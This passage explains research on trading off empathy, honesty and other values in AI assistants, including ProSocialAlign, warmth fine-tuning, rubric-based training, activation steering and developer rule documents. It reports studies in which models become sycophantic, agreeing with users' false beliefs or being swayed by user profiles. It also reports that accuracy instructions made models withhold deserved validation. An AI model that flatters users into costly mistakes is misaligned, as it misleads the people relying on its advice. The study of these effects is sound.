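No weights select C. If empathy has weight w, A's total is w and B's is 1 − w, so one of them always has at least 0.5. Yet neither A nor B beats C on both attributes. On a graph of honesty against empathy, C lies below the straight line from A to B, and a weighted sum can't select any reply in that region. If C scored 0.55 on both attributes, it would lie above the line and have the highest total whenever empathy had between 45% and 55% of the weight.

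Other rules do select C, the vaguer reply. A developer could require at least 0.4 on each attribute, or choose the reply whose lowest score is highest. C is the right choice only if a little of both qualities is better than all of one. A developer who looks only at averages could overlook this tradeoff. Sending A to half of the users and B to the other half gives an average of 0.5 on both attributes, which looks better than C, although no user gets a reply that is both kind and honest.

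Banerjee and colleagues use both objections to argue against relying on a weighted sum. ProSocialAlign is meant to remove harmful continuations first, then balance its five attributes among the safe replies that remain.

### How ProSocialAlign steers a reply

The training data consists of about 23,500 prompts, each with two replies that the researchers consider safe. About 3,500 of the prompts are harmful requests that a model wrote for the project, and the other 20,000 come from the Safe RLHF dataset.

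AI models rather than people labeled the replies for each attribute. HelpingAI2-9B, which its makers advertise as emotionally intelligent, scored replies for empathy and sensitivity. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored them for truthfulness and a non-judgmental attitude, and a reward model from Peking University scored them for helpfulness. The team dropped pairs with nearly equal scores separately for each attribute, so a pair that tied on empathy could still be used to train the model on truthfulness.

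To reduce harm, the team fine-tunes a copy of the assistant on harmful questions and answers, then subtracts the original's parameters from the copy's to get a "harm vector". The team keeps only the vector's largest entries and subtracts a multiple of them from the original parameters. For example, if a parameter is 0.50 in the original and 0.58 in the harmful copy, the difference is 0.08, and subtracting half of it gives 0.46.

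Subtracting the vector should make harmful text less likely, but nothing in the formulas rules it out, even though the paper describes this stage as a hard constraint that comes before everything else. With Mistral's 7B model as the assistant, ProSocialAlign lowered the share of harmful replies from 50% to 31% on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, and from 19% to 8% on ProsocialBench. Those reductions are large, but a hard constraint would have left almost no harmful replies. With Llama 3, prompting alone produced harmful replies to only 0.4% of ProsocialBench questions, so there was little left to remove.

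The reward model is a second language model that scores a reply by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to each token (a word or part of a word). The team leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Part of the adapter is the same for everyone, and the rest depends on the preference vector, so one reward model can serve both a user who wants 50% truthfulness and one who wants 50% empathy. The team draws a random preference vector at each training step, so the model learns to respond to any mix.

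Training computes a separate gradient for each attribute, multiplied by that attribute's weight. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how to adjust the parameters to fit that attribute's labels better. Two gradients conflict if they point in broadly opposite directions, which makes their dot product negative. ProSocialAlign then removes the conflicting part, using a technique from 2020 called gradient surgery:

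adjusted g₁ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

In a model with only two parameters, the gradient for empathy might be (1, 0) and the gradient for truthfulness (−0.5, 1). Their dot product is −0.5, so they conflict. The squared length of the truthfulness gradient is 1.25, and −0.5/1.25 is −0.4. The adjusted empathy gradient is therefore (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−0.5, 1), or (0.8, 0.4). Adjusting the truthfulness gradient in the same way, using the original empathy gradient, gives (0, 1).

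The training step is the average of the adjusted gradients, (0.4, 0.7), instead of the plain average, (0.25, 0.5). The adjusted step improves both empathy (0.4 against 0.25) and truthfulness (0.5 against 0.375) more than the plain average does, as measured by its dot product with each original gradient. The technique matters more when one gradient is much larger. If the truthfulness gradient were (−3, 1), the plain average would be (−1, 0.5), which makes empathy worse. The adjusted average would be (0.05, 0.65), which slightly improves empathy.

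When there are two attributes, the adjusted step never works against either. This isn't guaranteed with five, because adjusting the empathy gradient so that it no longer opposes sensitivity can make it oppose truthfulness again.

Gradient surgery stops training on one attribute from undoing training on another, but it doesn't settle the kind of value conflict that raters face either. If reply A is more empathetic and reply B more truthful, the preference vector still determines which one the reward model scores higher.

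When a user asks something, the assistant and the reward model choose each token together:

probability of a token ∝ assistant's probability × (reward model's probability)^(1/β)

Suppose the café reply could begin with "The" and go on to the rent, or with "Losing" and go on to the layoff. The assistant gives these words probabilities of 60% and 40%. The reward model, given a preference vector that weights empathy heavily, gives them 20% and 80%. With β at 1, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, so the reply begins with "Losing" 73% of the time. With β at 2, the reward model has less influence and this falls to 57%. The developer can change the balance for each user without retraining either model.

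### What the ProSocialAlign scores measure

The main measure is a weighted sum of a reply's scores on the five attributes, averaged over many replies. One sample reply in the paper scores 0.8 for empathy, 0.75 for sensitivity, 1 for a non-judgmental attitude, 0.9 for truthfulness and 0.793 for helpfulness. With the team's weights for mental health questions, its weighted sum would be 0.86.

These are the averages on ProsocialBench:

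| Method | Llama 3 | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Putting the weights in the prompt | 0.693 | 0.625 |
| Subtracting the harm vector only | 0.658 | 0.647 |
| Reward model trained on summed losses, without the harm vector | 0.644 | 0.481 |
| Gradients combined along their main shared directions | 0.682 | 0.703 |
| ProSocialAlign | 0.829 | 0.724 |

ProSocialAlign has a clear lead with Llama 3 but only a small one with Mistral, where the version that combines gradients along their main directions scores higher on three of the paper's five test sets, including 0.638 against 0.597 on HEx-PHI. It is unclear how much gradient surgery contributes, because the version with summed losses also leaves out the harm vector. The gap between 0.644 and 0.829 therefore reflects both changes.

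A more basic problem is that the same models labelled the training data and produced these scores. If HelpingAI2-9B gives certain stock phrases high empathy scores, the reward model learns to reward them, and HelpingAI2-9B then scores the resulting replies highly. The human comparison, in which ProSocialAlign had 87% of the wins, is better evidence that people notice a difference.

The truthfulness scores, like the guidelines for the human raters, seem to reward clear refusals. Both sample replies that received a full 1 were refusals of harmful requests, and neither written justification includes anything about checking facts. An assistant could therefore score very well on this measure and still get facts wrong, such as the café's rent.

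The measure also has the limitation that Banerjee and colleagues criticise in other methods. Because the measure is a weighted sum, the vaguer reply C would score 0.45 under any preference vector, and A or B would always score higher. A method that reliably found such middle options would score lower on this test than one that ignored them.

Steering barely changed the assistant's scores on standard exams. Llama 3 scored 68.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, down from 68.4% before steering, and its score on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, did not change. But exam questions rarely come from someone who is upset, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the steered model answers people who are.

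### Training a model to be warmer

Other researchers have trained models to show more of one quality and measured how the others changed. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style. They told GPT-4o to keep the meaning and facts the same, and compared 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the warmer replies. Newer models have replaced all five.

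The researchers tested each model on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions before and after warmth training. Error rates started between 4% and 35%, then rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The increases of 10 to 30 points in the abstract are presumably for particular models and conditions, since these averages are lower.

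The researchers also added a sentence or two to each question, in which the user expressed a feeling, a relationship to the model or a mistaken belief:

| What the user adds | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| An emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
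| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The increase was largest when the user was sad or already mistaken, and the café user may be both.

The warm models made 11 points more errors when the user expressed a false belief, but they also made about 7 points more when the user expressed no belief. Sycophancy therefore accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Their scores on MMLU and school mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model dropped 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who ran only those checks would probably have concluded that warmth training was harmless.

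In the most important control, the researchers fine-tuned "cold" versions of three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. After fine-tuning, the cold models' error rates were between 3 points higher and 13 points lower, and they made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition. This suggests that the warm models' extra errors came from warmth rather than from fine-tuning in general.

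*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes part of that conclusion. Based on controls trained on the same data, it attributes much of the loss after fine-tuning on ShareGPT, the collection Ibrahim and colleagues used, to a shift in the kind of data rather than to the warm rewriting. The cold models were also trained on ShareGPT conversations and mostly kept their accuracy, which seems to contradict this explanation. But cold rewriting also changes the style, and if direct, concise replies make a model more accurate, they could have offset damage from the data. The effect of warmth itself may therefore be smaller than 7.4 points, though probably not zero. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning for empathy improved empathy but weakened factual recall and honesty about beliefs.

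Both results depend on what counts as warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues included empathy, informal wording, inclusive pronouns such as "we", and validating language. Learning to validate people is close to learning to agree with them. The experiment therefore shows that these habits together reduced accuracy, but not whether a model that learned only to say "losing a job is hard" would make more mistakes about the rent.

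Ibrahim and colleagues also tried instructing three of the models to be warm, which produced smaller and less consistent losses. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* has some evidence for a similar idea. Training a model to adapt its tone to the task worked better for honesty and sycophancy, while training it to be warm raised empathy more consistently.

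### Pushing towards accuracy instead

If warmth makes an assistant somewhat less accurate, a developer might tell it to put accuracy first. *FIGS* (2026) tested this instruction on eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Of its 500 conversations, 390 push the model to agree when it shouldn't, and 110 call for some validation.

Without special instructions, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Seven of the eight failed to give deserved validation in at most 5.5% of cases. An instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight. But across all 500 conversations, the instruction also significantly increased failures to give deserved validation in every model except Kimi K3, and 51% of the new failures were severe.

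The effect doesn't seem to depend on the exact wording. On a subset of 200 scenarios, a three-sentence version of the accuracy instruction also made three out of four assistants colder. An instruction that explicitly allowed warmth still made two of them colder. So in the café case, telling an assistant that writes reply A to be accurate may produce something closer to B than to C.

*FIGS* can detect this only because it scores the two failures separately. A single sycophancy score would have shown a clear improvement.

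### Rubrics that reward validation

Developers increasingly train assistants on scores from an automated judge that follows a written rubric. A rubric for empathy seems to score that quality by itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak lean towards agreement in preference data, and they also tested whether such rubrics increase that lean.

They began with 3,602 values that appear in real conversations with an AI, and used a language model to find those most likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. They chose 20 of the strongest candidates, including empathy, supportiveness, courtesy and mentorship. Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each without being told that the study was about sycophancy. Each value also had an opposing rubric that suppressed it. The opposing rubric for empathy rewards factual accuracy and gives no credit for empathetic language unless it serves the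 truth.

The team then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on each rubric. For every prompt, the model wrote eight replies, the judge scored each from 1 to 5, and training made the replies with above-average scores more likely. After 1,000 steps, the team gave every copy the same set of about 3,300 messages and counted how often it agreed with a claim it should have challenged:

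| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Value emphasised | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Value suppressed | 36.93% |

Copies trained on emphasised rubrics agreed too readily more often than those trained on suppressed rubrics, by 2.95 percentage points, and the direction was the same for all 20 values. The gap was 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing when training stopped.

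About two of the 2.95 points come from emphasising the values, and the rest from suppressing them. The two points are the relevant figure for a developer choosing between a neutral rubric and an empathetic one. That figure is probably higher than it would be for a typical value, because the researchers had searched for values that would show the effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, the gap was positive for some, such as self-expression, and negative for others, such as realistic expectations.

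The wording of the rubrics explains much of the gaps. Under the social harmony rubric, the judge should favour replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", which is close to a definition of sycophancy. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points, and its rubric rewards replies that validate the user's views and penalises those that challenge the user's position. The empathy rubric is milder and mostly concerns the user's feelings, though it also penalises replies that fail to acknowledge the user's perspective.

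Empathy was also the only value whose suppressed version produced slightly more inappropriate agreement than the neutral rubric. With about 3,300 messages for each copy, a difference of a point or so for a single value could be chance, so we can't conclude much about empathy in particular from this.

The obvious remedy is to write rubrics that separate feelings from claims. A rubric could reward a reply for recognising that the user has lost a job, and separately for pointing out that the rent exceeds the revenue. Reply C would then score well on both, and reply A on only one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't test such rubrics. They also used one small model with one training method, so a larger model might respond quite differently even to the rubrics they did test.

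### Reading and shifting priorities inside a model

All of these methods score or adjust what a model writes. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, instead looked for signs of which value would take priority in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

The researchers wrote 379 requests that set one value against another, drawn from ten that include honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, privacy, autonomy and wellbeing. In one, a user wants a five-star review of a cousin's café that they haven't visited, which sets honesty against helpfulness. In another, which sets wellbeing against autonomy, a user has decided to cash out their retirement savings for a food truck and wants help with the paperwork. The researchers often stated in the system prompt which value should take priority, then reversed that instruction while keeping the request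 the same.

Kimi K2.6, another language model, scored each reply from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each of the two values. The margin is the difference between those scores. For example, a review that is very useful to the user but describes a made-up visit might score 20 for honesty and 90 for helpfulness, giving a margin of −70 for honesty over helpfulness.

The method then has three steps. For each pair of values, Che and Wu find the direction in the activations that best predicts the margin. They combine the directions from many pairs into one shared axis. Finally, they give each value a number on that axis, called a loading, chosen so that the differences between loadings match the directions as well as possible. In its simplest form, the prediction for two values i and j is:

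predicted margin = (loading of i − loading of j) × z

Here z is the position of the model's current activations on the shared axis. Suppose honesty has a loading of 0.3, privacy 0.1 and helpfulness −0.4. If z is 2, the prediction is 1.4 for honesty over helpfulness and 0.4 for honesty over privacy. These numbers can be used to rank replies, but they are not on the judge's scale. If z is −1, both predictions change sign, so which quality takes priority depends on what the model is processing at that moment as well as on the loadings.

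Because each value has its own loading, the method can predict results for pairs of values missing from its data. If the researchers have data on honesty against helpfulness and on privacy against autonomy, along with enough other pairs to connect them, they can predict honesty against privacy without labels for that pair. This helps a developer who adds a new rule about priorities and doesn't want to collect a new dataset for it.

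### How well the readings and steering work

Che and Wu tested the method on five open models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Phi families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They scored its predictions with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For pairs without labels of their own, the average ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across the models. Predictions were better when one of the values was helpfulness or autonomy, and worse when both were protective, as with fairness and privacy.

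With labels for that pair, the method could predict whether the model would break the stated priority before the model began its reply. On the three Qwen models, its AUROC was 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a simple classifier that read only the prompt. On ordinary requests with no stated priority, the method's AUROC was 0.73 to 0.79, while the classifier did no better than chance. A developer could use this prediction to decide when to have a second model check the reply. Once the reply was finished, reading the text worked nearly as well as the method.

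Che and Wu also tried to change the outcome. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, they fixed the activations at a chosen position along a pair's direction while the model read the request and wrote its reply. They pushed one way and then the other, and measured how far the average margin moved between the two:

| Pair | Average margin without steering | Change between the two pushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy over autonomy | −71.5 | +85.7 |
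| Harmlessness over helpfulness | +2.9 | +71.3 |
| Honesty over helpfulness | −49.8 | +41.6 |
| Honesty over wellbeing | −11.0 | +14.9 |
| Average of all ten pairs | | +52.5 |

The 41.6-point change for honesty over helpfulness is substantial, but it combines the effects of both pushes. If each contributed half, the push towards honesty would have moved the margin from about −50 to about −29, and replies would still have favoured helpfulness on average.

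The team built each pair's direction from that pair's own labels. For eight pairs, they could also build a direction from other pairs' labels. Steering with these changed the margin by an average of 42.8 points, compared with 59.0 for directions built from the eight pairs' own labels and 3.2 for random ones. Replies became somewhat less coherent with this kind of steering, scoring about 85 out of 100, compared with 91 without any steering.

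These figures come from about 20 requests per pair with two replies each, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. More than half of the replies in the main steering experiment were cut off at the length limit. One language model did all the judging, and the researchers had used some of the same requests to choose the strength of the push. When testing predictions, they also left out replies with a margin of less than 15 points. Among pairs of protective values, this excluded more than half of the Qwen models' replies, so the results provide little evidence about cases where neither value clearly wins.

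The loadings can also be wrong. When Che and Wu tried to predict new pairs from an early set of ten, they correctly placed non-manipulation above wellbeing but got honesty and privacy the wrong way round. Only one pair in the early set involved privacy, so they had little data for placing it. Adding six more pairs improved the result.

The ten values don't include empathy. The closest is wellbeing, which the paper defines as protecting someone's long-term wellbeing over their immediate wants. Telling the café user about the rent serves both honesty and wellbeing by that definition, so the small change for that pair doesn't show how hard it would be to trade honesty against kindness.

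The method also probably doesn't find a separate control for honesty. When the researchers steered one pair with a direction taken from another pair, the margin moved more than 10 points the intended way in 86% of 90 combinations. A single shared direction worked about as well as each pair's own. It seems mostly to separate doing what the user wants from protecting someone, whether through honesty, privacy or avoiding harm. Turning up honesty in the café case could therefore make the assistant more cautious in general. It might tell the user to see a financial adviser without mentioning the rent.

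## Who should decide when the qualities conflict

Suppose three of five raters in the café case prefer reply B, the blunt warning, and two prefer reply A, the warm praise. All five read both replies carefully and would choose the same way next week. The developer must then choose what to do with the comparison, and that choice determines whether the raters, the developer or the user decides which reply is better.

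### Dropping, counting or keeping the votes

If the developer drops the comparison, the assistant isn't trained on a preference that two in five raters reject. OpenAI dropped ties when it trained InstructGPT, and Anthropic dropped its raters' weakest preferences. Dropping a comparison loses almost nothing when the two replies hardly differ. But people will still ask the finished assistant about their cafés, and its answers will depend on what it learned from other comparisons. If most of those involved users who were right, it may have learned to agree with users whether or not they are right. The developer can at least keep the dropped prompts as a test and read the assistant's replies.

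A majority vote gives every rater an equal say, and it works well when there is a right answer. If each of five raters independently has a 70% chance of spotting the better reply, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. This reasoning doesn't help with Ines and Paul, who agree on what each reply is like. Adding more raters like them only measures the split more precisely. One argument for majorities is that an assistant has to follow some policy, and the most widely shared one is the easiest to justify. That is fair when the losing side loses little. In the café case, though, reply A would have won with one more vote, and it could cost the user their savings.

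The developer can also keep the spread of votes, using the distributional reward models described earlier. This records the raters' disagreement, but the assistant still has to send one reply. If it sent A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time to match the raters, two users with the same plan could get opposite advice by chance. The spread is more useful for flagging cases that need something other than a vote, such as a question to the user or a third reply.

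### Written rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

With a written rule, the developer decides in advance and in public. Users know what to expect, critics can object to the wording, and raters' personal leanings matter less. People do respond to such rules, as in the mushroom game, where instructions strongly affected how much weight guides put on usefulness.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, introduced the current version of the Model Spec, the company's public rules for its models. It has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Supporting human agency means helping people understand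 their options and make their own decisions. Care means considering the situation of everyone the model's work affects, following social and professional norms, and being dependable.

Care in this sense is closer to conscientiousness than to warmth. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that OpenAI had removed kindness and much of the guidance on loving humanity. He thinks this was a mistake, because loving humanity isn't a matter of style.

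The passages he quotes address the café case fairly directly. OpenAI doesn't want a model to optimise for immediate approval, which counts against A, or to decide privately what somebody "really" wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information and overlooked consequences, raise these when appropriate, and leave the decision to the user. Reply C, the kind warning with a suggestion, does this. B also gives the user the missing information, but OpenAI's rules now offer less help in judging its tone because most of the style guidance is gone.

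OpenAI has objected to flattery for some time. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* describes an earlier version of the Spec, which asked for a firm sounding board rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises.

A rule doesn't change a product until the company also changes the model. OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering in its chat product on the day it published the new Spec, but mainly for people on the free and cheapest plans. According to the notice reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same.

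Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the company asks its model, Claude, to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world", and to avoid deceptive actions. Anthropic wants Claude to be tactful in how it tells people the truth, but not to withhold the truth for the sake of tact. It also counts deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or placate someone, as a breach of honesty. The vaguer version of C in the previous section, which only hinted at the rent, would probably count as one.

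The standard allows what Anthropic calls performative assertions, such as playing devil's advocate or a character. The café user could ask Claude to make the best case for the plan, as long as both treat it as an exercise. Mowshowitz writes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that he keeps a similar code but accepts that many good people tell white lies more freely.

Mowshowitz sees OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as a description of good character. In the café case, both lead to something like C. Both also leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI's model has to decide when to raise an overlooked consequence, and Claude has to decide how tactful it can be before an answer becomes evasive.

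Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new Spec is that many of its new examples don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases, because several reasons all support the same obvious answer. The café case has the same weakness as a test of these rules, because honesty, avoiding harm and supporting the user's agency all favour mentioning the rent. It would be harder if the café had already failed and the user asked, a week later, whether it had been a stupid idea. The user could no longer avoid the loss, so honesty and kindness would favour different replies, with little else to help decide between them.

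### Why a rule doesn't apply itself

Razeghi (2026) draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, to argue in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that no list of rules can remove this need for judgement. A general principle doesn't settle which facts of a case matter, how broadly to read the principle, or how much it weighs against others. Somebody has to decide these things, whether by writing the instructions to raters, setting a rule for breaking ties or choosing a label. The finished label doesn't show those decisions, so a dataset can look as if it follows from its principles when other judgements produced many of the labels.

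The rule "put honesty before kindness" excludes A on almost any reading. But it doesn't settle how confident the assistant should sound about the user's revenue estimate, whether to add that a café has other costs besides rent, or whether to mention the layoff first, so two conscientious raters could follow it and still prefer different replies.

Razeghi cites Buyl and colleagues as evidence that such gaps are common. He says a large share of the comparisons they studied were cases of conflict or indifference, where the principles alone don't settle the choice. His argument also applies to the pairs where the principles agree, because GPT-4o had to interpret each principle before the researchers could tell that they agreed.

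Razeghi thinks rules are useful even if every rule needs an interpreter, and he draws a comparison with courts. Judges have discretion, but they explain their decisions, and others can review them. He wants developers to record why one principle prevailed over another in a given case, so that outsiders can check whether similar cases were treated alike. This is a good idea, but stated reasons can be unreliable, so reviewers would need to compare the decisions as well as the explanations. Razeghi argues for such records but does not test them.

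Razeghi also draws a practical conclusion about testing. A dataset that compares A with B can't show how often a finished assistant would ask a question, refuse to answer or write something else entirely. He gives a limit on how misleading the dataset can be:

|risk in use − risk on the dataset| ≤ 2 × L × TV

L is the largest possible loss from one reply, and TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the assistant's replies are from those in the dataset, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose half of the café replies in the dataset are A and half are B, while the finished assistant writes A 10% of the time, B 10% and C 60%, and asks a question the other 20%. TV is then 0.8. If encouraging the plan without mentioning the rent counts as a loss of 1 and everything else as 0, the risk is 0.5 on the dataset and 0.1 in use, a difference of 0.4. The formula allows a difference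 of up to 1.6, even though the largest possible loss is 1. The formula is a reason to read the assistant's own replies, but it doesn't help much in estimating how far the risk on a dataset is from the risk in use.

### Letting the user set the priorities

The user has to live with the consequences of acting on a reply, so perhaps they should decide which quality comes first. One user may want comfort from an assistant and another may want candour. Neither is mistaken, and a single policy for both will disappoint at least one of them.

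A steerable pluralistic model adjusts its choices to a stated profile of values instead of to the average person's. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, built one that chooses between existing replies. A language model is given five similar examples with scores, followed by all the candidate replies together, and writes a short reason and a score for each attribute. A simple formula then picks the reply whose scores are closest to the user's target, which sets a desired level from 0 to 1 for each attribute. Because the language model only scores the replies, its own preferences have less influence on the result. The same scores can be used for any number of users without running the model again.

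The team tested the method on two sets of human-labelled replies. The Moral Integrity Corpus has answers to moral questions from Reddit, labelled for six values such as care, fairness and loyalty. HelpSteer2 supplied scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The test was to pick the reply whose human labels were closest to a target, averaged over 50 or 60 randomly chosen targets. Guessing gets about half of these right:

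| Test | Model | Target described in the prompt | Scores compared with the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral questions | Llama 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral questions | Llama 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Scoring first works better than describing the target in the prompt, but it still picks the wrong reply about four times in ten on the moral questions. The targets were also drawn at random, not chosen by people, and some include low correctness or low care, which few users would want. Adams and colleagues suggest user studies as a next step.

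A target, unlike a weight, can also penalize a reply for being too honest. If the café scores are rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1, A scores 1 for empathy and 0.25 for honesty, and C scores 0.75 and 1. A user who cares half as much about honesty as about empathy might set a target of 1 for empathy and 0.5 for honesty. A is 0.25 away from that target and C is 0.56 away, so the system picks A, because C's extra honesty counts against it. With weights, C would win for all but the most extreme users. The researchers mention weighted goals as future work, and these would be much safer for a quality like honesty.

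Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, changed the model's training instead. Their method, preference-paired fine-tuning, shows a model the choices that two people with opposite preferences would make in the same situation. A single training step reduces the model's error on both choices. The aim is one model that can serve either person when it is told or can infer which preference applies.

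Their dataset has 4,652 items about four such oppositions: taking or avoiding risk, competing or collaborating, having something now or later, and deciding by intuition or analysis. None of them sets empathy against honesty. These are the shares of multiple-choice questions on which two of the models picked an option that fitted the requested preference:

| Training | Qwen 3B: one preference, its opposite | Llama 8B: one preference, its opposite |
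| --- | --- | --- |
| None, preference described in the prompt | 48%, 64% | 48%, 55% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the first preference | 85%, 35% | 94%, 64% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on both | 85%, 74% | 90%, 83% |
| Preference-paired fine-tuning | 88%, 82% | 92%, 86% |

Training the small Qwen model on one side made it much worse at serving the other. Including both sides in the data fixed most of this, and pairing them added a few more points. On a second dataset, Llama reached 96.67%, which the abstract gives as the best result, with ordinary fine-tuning on both sides.

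The abstract also reports a 44.76% improvement in matching individual users when the model infers their preferences from a few past choices. The same number appears in the results table as the small Qwen model's accuracy on questions with several right options, so it may be an accuracy score rather than an improvement.

The café user's preference about risk could reasonably change the advice. Someone who enjoys risk might want to hear how to test the idea cheaply, and a cautious person might want to hear about other jobs. Neither preference changes the fact that $4,500 is more than $4,000. Wang and colleagues measured whether replies fitted a preference and used a general knowledge test to check whether the models stayed capable. They did not measure whether a model tuned to a risk-taker would still mention the rent.

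### What happens when the assistant knows who is asking

Few people will fill in a table of weights, so in practice assistants infer what users want from profiles and past conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what such information does to an assistant's honesty. They wrote 3,298 messages, each for one of 953 invented people and each designed to tempt an assistant into agreeing with a doubtful claim. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, answered every message alone and then again with different material in front of it:

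| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| One-paragraph profile of the person asking | +6.97 |
| That profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 |
| That profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Somebody else's profile | Little change |
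| The conversation about maths, science and coding alone | −1.45 |

Without any added material, the models agreed inappropriately with about 22% of the messages, going by the averages for users of different openness. An increase of 6.97 points therefore raises that rate by almost a third. All fourteen models got worse with the profile, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The increase was the same whether the claim had medium or high stakes.

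The controls show that neither a longer prompt nor the mere presence of a profile causes the effect, since a stranger's profile did almost nothing. But the team wrote each message with a particular person in mind, so that person's profile may have made some doubtful claims seem more believable. The people were also invented and the messages unusually tempting, and the researchers say the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

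This is a serious objection to letting an assistant guess a user's priorities, but a weaker one to letting users state them. The models had to infer from a profile what the person would like to hear, whereas a user who writes "be frank with me" has told them. In the same experiment, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who sounded closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who sounded open to it, so what a user signals in the message can matter more than a profile.

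A developer can also limit what users may adjust. Users could set the tone, length and order of topics, but nobody could lower honesty below a fixed minimum. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced, let personalisation in OpenAI's own products change only guidelines, the weakest kind of rule. Under the new version, according to Mowshowitz, users can still explicitly override the rules at the next level up. Whether a user can switch honesty off thus depends on the level at which a developer places it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out profiles held in memory, or summarising them differently, when a question calls for a factual correction.

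Such a minimum is paternalistic. Some users in distress already know the facts and want an hour of encouragement, and they might resent an assistant that keeps bringing up the rent. But a single mention would bother them very little, while a user who has overlooked the rent could lose their savings.

### Asking for a better reply

The developer could ask a person or a model to write a new reply to the prompt, like C, instead of choosing between A and B. Ines and Paul disagreed about A and B, but both preferred C.

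Raters would then compare C with both A and B. If C wins both times, the developer can train on those two results and leave out the divided vote between A and B. The reward model learns to rank C, which avoids the conflict, above both, but these comparisons don't teach it how to rank A against B.

It isn't always possible to write a new reply that is both honest and kind. If a user asks only for a mark out of ten for their first novel, and an honest mark is four, the reply has no room to soften it. An attempt at compromise can produce a six, which is neither kind nor true. Raters should therefore check that the new reply is about as honest as the franker of the two originals and nearly as kind as the warmer one, not just whether they like it. If several attempts fail, the developer has learned that the conflict is real and needs a rule.

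Writing new replies also costs more than counting votes, and the writer's own priorities will affect the replies. The expense is easier to justify for conversations about health, money or grief than for conversations about necklaces and hot pots.

This approach has some indirect support. Guides in the mushroom game put less weight on usefulness when they were free to look for a statement that was both true and useful. *FIGS* suggests that a developer's request for accuracy won't be enough to produce replies like C, since that instruction made most models colder. None of the experiments described so far compares an assistant trained on replies like C with one trained on votes between A and B.

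### Whose priorities a rule should express

When no reply satisfies both sides, someone has to write the rule, and so far company staff have mostly done it. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can understand and help shape. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), it presented the first draft as a complement to its "collective alignment" work, which seeks public views on how models should behave. The case for asking the public is that a user who dislikes a rule has more reason to accept it if people like them had a say.

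Public input is useful for choosing principles, but that alone doesn't settle which principle takes priority when they conflict. The starter statements from Collective Constitutional AI, for example, have no order of priority, so Buyl and colleagues had to estimate one from raters' choices, and the order differed between datasets.
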